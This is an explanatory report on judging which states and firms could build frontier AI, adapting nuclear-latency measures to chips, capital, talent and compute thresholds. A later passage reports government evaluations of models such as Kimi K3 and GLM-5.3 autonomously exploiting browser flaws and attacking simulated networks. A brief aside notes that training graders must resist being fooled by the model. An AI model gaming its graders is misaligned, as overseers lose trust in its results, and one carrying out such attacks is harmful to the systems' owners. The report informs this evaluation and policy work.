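# Which states and firms could build frontier AI: how to judge it from chips, capital, talent, data and institutions

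## What it takes to build a frontier model, and why latency is a useful way to ask who could

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose measured capability is at or close to the best in the world at a stated date. Such models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and very few organisations make them. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, give Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok as examples. They call the United States and China "producer states" and everyone else, to varying degrees, "dependent states". According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index that the Center for a New American Security updated in August 2026, those two countries have 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, though that share rests on a mid-2025 survey of chip clusters. Companies there have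 also developed virtually all of the top-ranked models.

It is harder to tell who else could build a frontier model than who builds one now. A country without one may lack the chips or the people, or it may have most of what it needs and find it cheaper to buy access from an American firm. From outside, the two cases look alike until access stops. Many governments are trying to change their position. CNAS counts 184 publicly backed "sovereign AI" projects, but more than three-fifths of them disclose a foreign partner, usually an American one. Judging what such projects could lead to requires knowing what building a model involves.

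### How developers make a frontier model

Developers start by collecting text, code and images from across the internet. They remove duplicates and harmful material, and increasingly add synthetic data, which is text generated by other AI models. They then pre-train the model, which is a large network of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely next time. After trillions of tokens, the developers have a "base model", which contains most of the finished product's knowledge.

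*K2-Horizon* (2026), by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, fully documents six models, including their data, code and training logs. The largest has 375 billion parameters. It competes with strong downloadable models but trails on expert-level science, so it is below the frontier, though it went through the usual training stages. The team pre-trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. This second stage, which the team calls mid-training, increased the length of the documents the model could handle to 512,000 tokens.

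A base model continues text but is not yet very good at following instructions or finishing a job. Post-training fixes that, partly by showing the model good examples to imitate and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, as Barber and Denain describe it for the research group Epoch AI, the model gets a task and a set of actions it may take, and it makes several attempts. A grader, usually automatic, scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to favour whatever the successful attempts did. If the task is a software project with a failing test, for example, the grader runs the tests. The model learns nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, so developers need a great many tasks at the right difficulty. They also need graders that the model cannot fool. The Abu Dhabi team used reinforcement learning to train five separate versions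 of its model for skills such as web search and tool use, merged them in a few minutes, and finished with another round of imitation. Post-training took 13.3 days of running time, not counting preparation and queueing.

Frontier developers have come to rely more on post-training. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pre-training about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and the leading developers then turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of models they already had. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. If so, an actor with a good base model is closer to the frontier than its released products suggest. A good base model is still necessary, though,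 and SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI has since started making progress on pre-training again.

Building a frontier model also takes research to work out what to run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the final training run, which produces the released model, as the last step in a long exploration. Before it, companies test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Final runs took about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024, and under a quarter at two smaller Chinese firms, MiniMax and Z.ai. A follower should be able to skip some of that exploration, because ideas leak through publications and rumours, and because knowing that something works saves effort. The evidence for this is thin, since it covers only three companies. MiniMax put a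 larger share into final runs than OpenAI, as one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

Experiments matter so much because most projects have the resources for only one full pre-training run, which takes months and hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one specialised AI chip working for one hour). *No Second Run* (2026), an account by SII and Xinxu AI of training a 30-billion-parameter model, describes how the team first ran two pilots, stopped at one trillion and three trillion tokens, to find faults in the data and the software. At the same one-trillion-token mark, the average score on 22 tests rose from 47.8 in the first pilot to 56.8 in the main run. The team was newly formed and did all this in three months, which is encouraging for latecomers, although its model is less than a tenth the size of the Abu Dhabi one.

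All of these stages consume compute, meaning computing power used to develop or run AI. People measure it as a stock of chips or as a number of operations in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of that year's evidence on the blog Inside Privacy. An Nvidia H800, a common training chip in China, performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so one chip running at that speed would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers get perhaps 15 to 35 per cent of the peak during pre-training, on Denain and Wu's assumptions, and at that rate 100,000 chips would finish in five to eleven weeks.

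This is why the work happens in very large data centres. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, says that pre-training usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Staying at the front costs far more. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed roughly $50 billion to compute for 2026, for both research and serving customers. The organisations that own AI chips are only partly the same as those that build frontier models. Anthropic and Google rent some of their capacity from SpaceX, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

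A gate is an input without which an actor cannot build a frontier model, whatever else the actor has. Money cannot replace chips if nobody will sell them, and chips are no use to a team that has never kept a large training run going. CNAS writes that only a handful of countries have "the compute, data, talent, and capital" for competitive frontier models, which implies that a country needs all four.

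An actor can avoid part of this by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and so inheriting somebody else's pre-training. Another shortcut is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Most countries with model projects adapt a foreign open-weight model to local languages and needs; CNAS found only 21 projects, as of June 2026, that were training smaller models from scratch. Neither shortcut produces a model better than the best existing one, because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from and a downloaded model is only as good as what its developer chose to release.

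### Latency, in Japan and in Europe

Latency is the capacity to build something one has not built, usually stated as the time it would take from a decision to start. The idea comes from the study of nuclear weapons, where scholars have tried several ways of measuring it, and Japan is the standard case. Japan reprocesses spent reactor fuel into plutonium, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb. Japan's Cabinet Office, in its *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), counted 44.4 tons of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, 9.9 tons of it in the country and the rest in Britain and France. Japan has no bomb, and Albessard (2026), in *Japan and Nuclear Weapons*, lists the obstacles: gaps in detonation, metallurgy and miniaturisation, a 1955 law that limits nuclear energy to peaceful uses, treaty commitments, public opposition and the risk to the American alliance. Officials studied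 the option several times, notably in 1968, 1970 and 1995, and each time found that the disadvantages outweighed the benefits. Estimates of how long Japan would need vary. In a Reuters story excerpted by the think tank Defense Priorities, *Trump shock spurs Japan to think about the unthinkable* (2025), a senior lawmaker says as little as six months, while the analyst Jennifer Kavanagh says a couple of years for a device that fits on a missile. They disagree, but their estimates also differ partly because they are describing different weapons.

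Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) apply the idea to AI in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, published in the online magazine Lawfare in May. They argue that Europe cannot compete at the frontier because of the capital, energy and research it would take. They also reject the cheaper plan of simply adopting American models, since Europe would have no fallback if access stopped. They think Europe needs the capacity to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis. They call this AI latency and cite Japan as the clearest example of nuclear latency.

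Under the proposal, a coalition of willing countries would each contribute some national base, such as the company Mistral in France or a scaled-up AI Security Institute in Britain. They would run a permanent programme to distil and adapt open-weight models, modelled on Singapore's SEA-LION project, and would pay for shared datasets and enough compute on their own soil for serious pre-training. Each would retain people in the country who know every stage of the work. Governments would practise switching between suppliers, so that replacing a model in an emergency becomes routine. The members would also agree beforehand on what counts as a crisis, with a commitment like NATO's Article 5 to start the build, so that they don't lose time arguing about the trigger after a cut-off.

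Ward-Jackson and McBride do not specify how long "quickly" is or how many chips would be required. CNAS reports that a South Korean consortium under SK Telecom pre-trained a 519-billion-parameter model from scratch in about 73 days, on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips, as part of a project lasting about four months. It therefore seems plausible that a model below the frontier would take months rather than years. But the consortium already had its engineers and had bought the chips from an American company. Latency that lasts only while another state or firm keeps supplying an input is conditional latency, and European latency would probably be conditional too.

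Another objection is commercial. *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, from the newsletter Silicon Continent, argues that in trading, legal work or competition between firms, a slightly better model can bring an enormous gain, so the second-best developer earns almost nothing. It puts Mistral's revenue at under one per cent of Anthropic's. This doesn't weaken the case for having a fallback in an emergency, since a fallback, like an oil reserve, doesn't have to win customers. It does weaken Ward-Jackson and McBride's claim that the investment would pay for itself in peacetime, and much of the political argument for the spending depends on that claim.

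The nuclear comparison is also imperfect because AI latency decays without upkeep. A bomb design from decades ago would still work, but a model that was good enough two years ago may be useless against a rival's current model. A model can also be good enough without being at the frontier, so a state can have the kind of latency Ward-Jackson and McBride want and still be nowhere near building a frontier model.

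### Who needs the answer

Governments that restrict exports need to estimate latency because the value of a restriction is the delay it causes. The delay depends on the binding gate, the one that currently sets the earliest date an actor could build a frontier model, so that easing any other gate would not help. Withholding chips may delay a country that has the engineers and the money by years, but it changes little for now if the country has no team capable of using them. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and Washington had dropped most of the controls by 2000.

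States that rely on foreign models worry about losing access to them. In June 2026 a US licensing order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for all users worldwide, and the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be withdrawn overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where Europe built Galileo, at great cost and despite its alliance with the US, because Washington might deny it the GPS signal. Before paying for an AI equivalent, a government would want to know whether it would become independent or just depend on foreign chips instead of foreign models.

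Negotiators of an agreement to limit AI development need to know who must sign it and how soon an outsider or a cheat could catch up. The American and Chinese governments could make a pact hold for five years if only their firms could reach the frontier in that time, but not if ten countries could do it in eighteen months. Nuclear diplomacy suggests that an agreement can work despite latent states, which could build a weapon but have not, so long as inspectors can monitor the critical material. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use in 2025. The time needed to build a weapon also helps. Albessard thinks it inconceivable that Japan could pursue one without China, North Korea or Russia noticing, and the months or years of work would give them a chance to respond.

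To assess latency in AI, an analyst first chooses a measure and defines the target, including the date and whose permission the actor may rely on. The analyst then examines the inputs: chips and electricity, money, people and their know-how, data and whatever the actor can copy from existing models, and the institutions needed to make these work together. Next come export controls, which can change what an actor can get. Finally, the analyst combines these constraints into an estimate of how long the actor would need to build a frontier model, and applies this method to particular firms and states.

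## Choose a measure of latency: what nuclear studies tried and where each measure failed

In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told its member states that by some estimates 40 countries or more knew how to make nuclear weapons. If they also had the necessary highly enriched uranium or plutonium, he said, the world would be relying mainly on their good intentions. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan 2010) describes how others repeated the number without the condition about material. Greenpeace announced in 2005 that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons "in several months", and the Austrian government told a treaty meeting in 2007 that about 40 had the technical capability. In 2006 ElBaradei worried about a future with another 20 or 30 near-nuclear states if more countries built plants for making their own nuclear fuel. Several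 writers reported that these states already existed.

The missing condition mattered because know-how was the easier part. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, young American physicists produced a credible bomb design without access to secrets. But building the bomb would also have required fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. In AI, too, many countries have researchers who know how to train a large model and could try if they had the chips, but the number of such countries is a poor guide to how many could succeed soon. CNAS's count of sovereign AI projects could be misread in a similar way.

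Sagan distinguishes latency from self-sufficiency, which is how far a state could get without outside help, and thinks much of the literature confused the two. No state has built a bomb entirely alone. Even the American and Soviet programmes drew on German scientists, and on allies or spies. For AI, France's self-sufficiency is whether it could train a frontier model without foreign chips, while its latency is how soon it could train one with chips it can buy. If the seller can refuse, the latency estimate depends on sales continuing.

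### Adding up indicators

Political scientists first tried to measure latency from industrial statistics. Stephen Meyer's 1984 book used ten indicators, including uranium deposits, steel production and electricity supply. Meyer had no direct figures for some of the skills involved, so he inferred them from other facts. He assumed that a state had nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years, and that it had specialists in explosives and electronics if it made cars, or assembled them and also made radios and televisions. On these criteria, 34 states could have made a bomb in 1982. Richard Stoll's update gave 48 for 1992, but some of the increase came from Stoll's assumption that any state could buy uranium, whereas Meyer had required a state to have its own deposits.

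Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, cut the list to seven: uranium, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear engineers, electronics and explosives specialists, nitric acid production, and electricity. A country gets one point for each, for a score of 0 to 7. They chose yes-or-no scoring because they saw no clear way to decide how much of anything was enough. Their index has a correlation of 0.987 with Meyer's, but this is limited evidence that either is accurate, since the two use much the same stand-ins and would share the same mistakes.

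The mistakes were large. For 2001, Trinidad and Tobago scores 5 out of 7, lacking only uranium and reactor experience. North Korea scores 4, because it lacked chemical engineers, nitric acid and explosives specialists. Yet North Korea had already separated plutonium from reactor fuel, and it tested a nuclear device five years later. Sagan also points out that Egypt scored higher than South Africa, which had built six bombs in the 1980s and still held at least 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Because the measure adds up its inputs, any input can make up for any other, so nitric acid and assembled cars counted for more than separated plutonium.

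These errors affected arguments about policy. Jo and Gartzke concluded that enthusiasm for the Non-Proliferation Treaty was misplaced because technology spread despite it. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, relying on Stoll's data, argued that controls on the supply of nuclear technology were becoming less useful. Sagan thinks neither conclusion follows, because the data never showed that dozens of states were close to a bomb. Overcounting the countries able to build frontier AI could likewise make chip controls look futile.

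The AI counterpart would award points for things like computer science graduates, research papers, cloud data centres, venture capital and a national language dataset. A rich country with good universities could outscore a country with a large stock of chips and one excellent team, even though the second country would probably finish a frontier model first.

A statistical model can improve on simple addition. Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, object that the older indices treat every indicator as equally informative and free of measurement error. They estimate a state's nuclear proficiency as a hidden quantity, using a method called item response theory. Examiners use the same method to estimate a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. In a common version, the probability that a state has a given indicator is

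P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the state's hidden proficiency, b is the level at which a state has an even chance of having the indicator, and a measures how sharply the indicator separates weaker states from stronger ones. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a state's proficiency is 0 or 2, and looks at two indicators that both have b = 1. If a is 0.5, finding the indicator multiplies the odds in favour of the higher level by about 1.6. If a is 3, it multiplies them by about 20. An index that adds up points would give one point for either.

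This is an improvement, and the method also produces a margin of error for each state. But θ has no units, so nobody can convert a proficiency of 1.4 into the number of months that a government deciding on an export control wants to know. The model also measures whatever the indicators have in common. If most of the AI indicators rise with national wealth, θ may mostly measure wealth, a problem that better statistics would not fix.

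### Looking for the necessary plant

The alternative is to test only for the ability to produce fissile material, which a bomb programme cannot do without. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, count a country as latent if it has a plant that can enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel into plutonium. They checked the 69 countries that had built a research reactor and required at least two independent sources for each plant. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries developed this capacity, and ten of them went on to build weapons. The test avoids some of the indices' strangest results, such as the full marks that Jo and Gartzke's scoring gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela in 2001, when none of them had a plant that could produce fissile material.

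The figure of 31 is still easy to misread because it covers 73 years. Even in the peak year, 1987, only 22 countries had such plants in operation. The figure also includes countries such as Yugoslavia, whose plants could make only laboratory quantities of plutonium. Fuhrmann and Tkach record the size of each plant so that other researchers can set a stricter cut-off. The list may also be missing some recent plants, because 21 of the 31 countries built at least one covertly.

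Governments and inspectors often look at fissile material, and analysts estimate how long a state would need to produce enough for a first bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) explains that this became the usual measure because fissile material is a critical bottleneck and is easier to observe and count than weapon design or military planning. Levite and Dalton also warn that relying on this measure alone can be very misleading.

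From the early 1990s, American intelligence agencies held that North Korea had one or possibly two nuclear weapons, because they believed it had enough plutonium. When it first tested a device in 2006, the explosion was probably below one kiloton, surely less than its leaders intended. Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?*, concludes that having enough material was very different from having a bomb, and that two American administrations had greatly overestimated North Korea.

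For AI, the counterpart of an enrichment plant is a data centre with enough chips for a frontier pre-training run. This is probably the best single sign of latency, and satellite pictures and company accounts make large sites hard to hide. But an enrichment plant usually works for the state where it stands, whereas the owner of a data centre can rent it to a customer anywhere. Counting data centres by country would therefore credit the host country with capacity that a foreign customer may be using. The threshold is also a matter of judgment, since one of tens of thousands of chips would admit many more actors than one of hundreds of thousands. As in North Korea, an actor may also have the material but not yet be able to make it work.

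### Estimating the time

Other researchers measured latency as the number of years a country would need to build a bomb. Albert Wohlstetter's team estimated in 1977 that nine countries with fissile material, including Japan and West Germany, could have a bomb within one year. Fifteen countries with a reactor but no separated material, including Pakistan and Israel, would need four years, and all other countries at least six. Jo and Gartzke date the start of Pakistan's programme to 1972 and its first weapon to 1987, ten years after the estimate rather than four. They count Israel as a nuclear state from 1966, which the team did not know when it made its estimate.

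In 2006 Robert Harney and colleagues made a much more detailed estimate. They listed 196 tasks between a stock of 120 tons of milled uranium ore and six finished weapons, and calculated that the work would take 338 weeks at a normal pace or 260 in a crash programme. Sagan objects that the figures come from American experience, which may bias them either way. American engineers were unusually competent, so other countries could take longer, but they were also unusually careful. For example, the plan includes 24 weeks for checking the speed of the gun that fires one piece of uranium into another, and a government in a hurry or with a smuggled design could cut much of that.

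A third study, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in 2005, covered many countries, including those that failed. Of 18 countries that took an interest in centrifuge enrichment, seven succeeded, taking 14 years on average to reach production. Sagan regards even these averages as a poor guide to later programmes, because export controls have tightened and the early cases mix industrial states with poor ones. The time from starting a programme to having a weapon also varies widely. On Jo and Gartzke's dates, it was eight years for South Africa, 11 for Israel and 15 for Pakistan.

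The most developed version comes from Texas A&M University. *Quantifying Nuclear Weapons Latency* (Sweeney, Slanker and colleagues, 2009) defines latency as the time a state would need to build a nuclear weapon, given its technology, its resources and the priority it gives the programme. Sweeney's doctoral dissertation, *Nuclear Weapons Latency* (2014), simulates this time with a stochastic Petri net, which works like a project plan. Each task can start only when the tasks it depends on are complete, and the computer draws its duration at random from a plausible range. Running the simulation many times produces a spread of finishing dates.

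Tasks can run side by side, so the total time can be less than the sum of their lengths. If designing a weapon takes one to two years and producing the uranium takes four to eight, a faster design hardly changes the finishing date. The simulation can therefore show which acquisitions would shorten the total time. When Sweeney applied it to South Korea, adding any one of three fuel-processing technologies shortened the time, and commercial uranium enrichment shortened it most. The smuggler and engineer A.Q. Khan changed Pakistan's route to the bomb but may have barely changed how long it took.

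Sweeney's tool assumes that the state has decided to build a weapon, that the analyst knows the possible routes, and that the analyst can estimate how long each task takes. In the dissertation, Sweeney checks the method against the American, Pakistani and South African programmes, which is about the best test available because nobody can run an experiment on a future programme. With only three cases, a match to history is weak evidence that the method would predict the next programme.

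Estimates also depend on who makes them. Levite and Dalton note that scientists inside a programme may underestimate the difficulties or promise their leaders too much, as Iraqi scientists apparently did to Saddam Hussein. Foreign experts tend to reason from what their own countries did decades ago. For AI, the obvious danger is to reason from OpenAI or Google. A follower may need a smaller research budget than theirs, but it also lacks their experienced staff and so could take longer than they did.

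### A date, with the gates behind it

A time estimate is still the best measure for AI, as long as the analyst shows the separate gates behind it. Governments and firms can use its units, and to produce one the analyst must specify what the actor is trying to build, how hard it would try and who would help it, all of which an index lets the analyst leave vague.

Outside estimates suggested that Japan could build a nuclear weapon in months, but an internal Japanese study reportedly calculated three to five years, according to Sagan. The internal study assumed that Japan would build a new breeder reactor, a larger reprocessing plant and a prototype warhead small enough for a missile.

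Assessing each gate separately shows which conditions the estimate depends on. If an analyst writes that a country needs three years, including two and a half to get enough chips, a reader who knows of an unreported chip order can change that part and leave the rest. Separate gates also prevent strength in one area from offsetting a gap in another, which is how Trinidad came out ahead of North Korea. The analyst can combine the gates at the end, allowing for work that goes on at the same time.

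A badly chosen gate does as much harm as a badly chosen index, though. Stoll called each of his ten conditions necessary, and by that standard North Korea could not have built a bomb in 1992. But the conditions were statistics chosen for convenience, and North Korea could do the chemistry without a car industry. A sensible check is to look for anyone who has succeeded without meeting the condition. In AI, a rule that large models need tens of thousands of chips would have excluded SK Telecom's consortium, which used at most 1,536. Its model was below the frontier, so chips may still be a gate there, but the analyst should base the number on what the target model requires, not on what the richest companies own.

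None of these measures shows whether a state would choose to build a weapon. The 21 countries without nuclear weapons that Fuhrmann and Tkach count as latent include the Netherlands, which has never shown serious interest in having them. Some writers include motive in their definition of latency. Levite and Dalton reserve "latency" for capacity that a state accumulates without meaning to create a weapons option, and put it more than two years from a bomb. They call the deliberate creation of such an option "hedging". A "threshold" state has gone further and could have a device within three to six months of deciding to build one. These distinctions help diplomats, who must respond to motives, but an estimate of capacity is easier to check if it leaves motives out.

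Priority is harder to leave out, because a government that wants a weapon but puts little effort into building one will take longer. Sagan recounts that in the 1960s Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, started a nuclear weapons programme but gave it little money, partly because its head was an ally of Nasser's main rival. The practical solution is to assume a decision to build and then state the level of effort, as Harney did with normal and crash programmes. NSSPI, the nuclear security centre at Texas A&M, wants its tool to put numbers on a state's motivation as well. That may bring the estimate closer to what would happen, but it mixes a guess about politics into a calculation about engineering. Sweeney found that modelling the state's choice of route added many more assumptions.

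In AI, the reverse of Japan's case is more common. Governments announce that they want their own models, but it is unclear whether they could build them. Evidence of ambition is easy to find, so an analyst has to be careful not to count it as evidence of capacity.

### How well the nuclear comparison holds

In one respect the method may work better for AI than for bombs. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, controls trade in a list of goods that have both civil and nuclear uses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three companies. A latecomer therefore has fewer places to turn if a supplier refuses, and an analyst has fewer suppliers to watch. Belfield says the case would weaken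 if more computing power stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to train with much less of it or across scattered sites. The comparison also somewhat overstates AI's advantage, since chips made by a few companies can have many owners. Unlike plutonium, chips are an ordinary commercial product that companies buy in the thousands.

Models, unlike bombs, can be copied at almost no cost. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through its hardware but accept that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. They add that chips, which give off no radiation, are harder to detect than uranium. Anyone who downloads a strong open-weight model has its capability at once, so latency in the nuclear sense applies to building a new model. A government worried about misuse would instead need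 to measure who can obtain and run existing models.

The computing power needed to train a frontier AI model also keeps rising, whereas the nuclear threshold of 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium stays the same. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. A country that set out in 2019 to acquire enough computing power to train that year's best model would have had far too little for a frontier model by the time it succeeded. An estimate of who could build frontier AI therefore has to state the year it applies to.

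AI also has no equivalent of a first nuclear test. Hymans defends the test as the marker of a weapon state because it is public and hard to dispute, and because the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a device before 1967. He admits that the test is an imperfect marker. Tests with yields below about six kilotons have tended to raise technical doubts, and the bomb dropped on Hiroshima was of an untested type. AI models, by contrast, score somewhat higher or lower than their rivals on a range of exams and tasks, and somebody has to decide how close to the best counts as the frontier.

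Many writers reject the nuclear comparison more broadly. Hatz reviewed 43 studies that use it and collected the objections. Klyman and Piliero point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, and that private companies do much of the work on AI. Stewart stresses that AI is digital and hard to detect. Sepasspour adds that its development is fast and uncertain, and Boudreaux and colleagues note that people disagree about how dangerous it is.

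Hatz replies that most uses of the analogy don't depend on a close similarity between AI and nuclear technology. The analogy provides a vocabulary for strategic problems and cautionary examples of failed policies, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. On verification, Hatz cites Baker, who thinks the problems may be manageable if inspectors focus on physical things such as chips.

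The nuclear comparison can provide a useful vocabulary even if its numbers are wrong, which is a fair answer to critics who think it is worthless. But an estimate of how soon Britain or Saudi Arabia could build a frontier model is only as good as its numbers. For the method to work, AI must resemble nuclear weapons in requiring scarce inputs that take time to acquire, and outsiders must be able to see at least some of those inputs. Chips and large data centres meet that requirement at present. The objection about private companies is stronger, because nuclear studies took the state as their unit. OpenAI's capacity becomes America's only if the government can direct the company or keep it from moving abroad, so firms and states need separate estimates.

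## Fix the target: which frontier, by what date, and with whose permission

How soon a firm or state could build a frontier model depends largely on what counts as one. In early December 2026, three American companies meet a strict definition, while a few dozen models would probably meet a definition based on the size of the training run. The answer also depends on whether the analyst holds the target at today's level or lets it rise, and on whether they assume foreign suppliers will keep selling. Two careful analysts who make different choices can reach dates years apart for the same country.

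### Where the frontier begins

Regulators have tended to set the threshold by training compute. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before starting it, and an outsider can convert the figure into a number of chips. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) identifies OpenAI's GPT-4 as the first model to pass that level, in 2023. The threshold therefore covers anyone who can repeat a run now more than three years old.

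Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ helps only for a while. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above that level. It projects about 30 such models (plausibly 10 to 80) by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, assuming that the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. If that trend has held, the largest runs now use about 16 times as much compute as Grok-3 did, and a model just over 10²⁶ is well behind them.

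A threshold that moves with the largest training run works better. Epoch AI also counted the models each year that used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The historical median is three a year, and the trend points to 11 in 2030. But applying this threshold requires knowing how much compute the largest run used, and developers now disclose less. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 but almost nothing about GPT-4.

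Compute thresholds also miss improvements from post-training. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, whose skill at hacking alarmed American researchers. According to the announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), every gain over the previous version came from post-training on the same base model. The two versions would therefore count as one model in a tally of large pre-training runs.

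Epoch AI's index combines many tests into one score, which measures what a model can do regardless of how its developer built it. The November issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The October issue (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon 166. An analyst who counts every developer within eight points of the leader as being at the frontier, a margin about equal to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, would include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. With a margin of five points, Argon would have qualified in October and dropped out in November, even though the model had not changed.

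How far a developer appears to lag also depends on the choice of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging all models by one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to the era that produced it. In July 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in the front-end coding tests run by Arena, a ranking service, so by that measure Moonshot had no lag.

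A week later two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which describes two tests of K3's ability to attack computer systems. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the 24 per cent scored by GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

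The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the best closed models. The network had no defenders, and its builders had deliberately built a route through it. The testers ran the American models with their safeguards off, so K3 was compared with what those models can do rather than what customers get.

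Such results suggest that the line could also be drawn at a specific dangerous ability. Governments care about these abilities, but it's hard to say when a model has one. K3 qualifies if the standard is carrying out an attack from start to finish in one attempt out of ten, but not if it is running code inside a modern browser. GLM-5.3 is a similar case. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it can build complete attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview first did in April. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's researchers found much the same. In their tests, GLM-5.3 compromised six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, though they could not repeat this with Chrome.

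This yardstick is also less useful for estimating latency now that GLM-5.3's weights are public, because having the ability no longer shows that a state or firm could build such a model. A general index is the better default. An analyst can state the margin in months instead of points, using capability lag, which is the time between the leader and a follower reaching the same measured capability.

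Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. If "close to the best" means within six months, both firms belong to the frontier. If it means within three, Moonshot misses by a day or two, though it qualified on 4 November, when it released the weights and the lag was 64 days. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower's next release, so analysts should compare lags measured at release.

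### A fixed level or a moving frontier

Ward-Jackson and McBride's "good enough" model for Europe is a fixed target, or close to one, and a fixed target gets cheaper to reach every year. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an image classifier with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a nearly fourfold fall each year. Better algorithms, which halved the computation needed about every nine months, contributed more to this fall than better chips, which doubled the computing power a dollar buys about every two years.

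At that rate, an actor whose budget is a tenth of what a model costs to train today could train an equally good one about 21 months from now. The cost of training language models may not fall as fast, though GPT-3's roughly did. It cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price.

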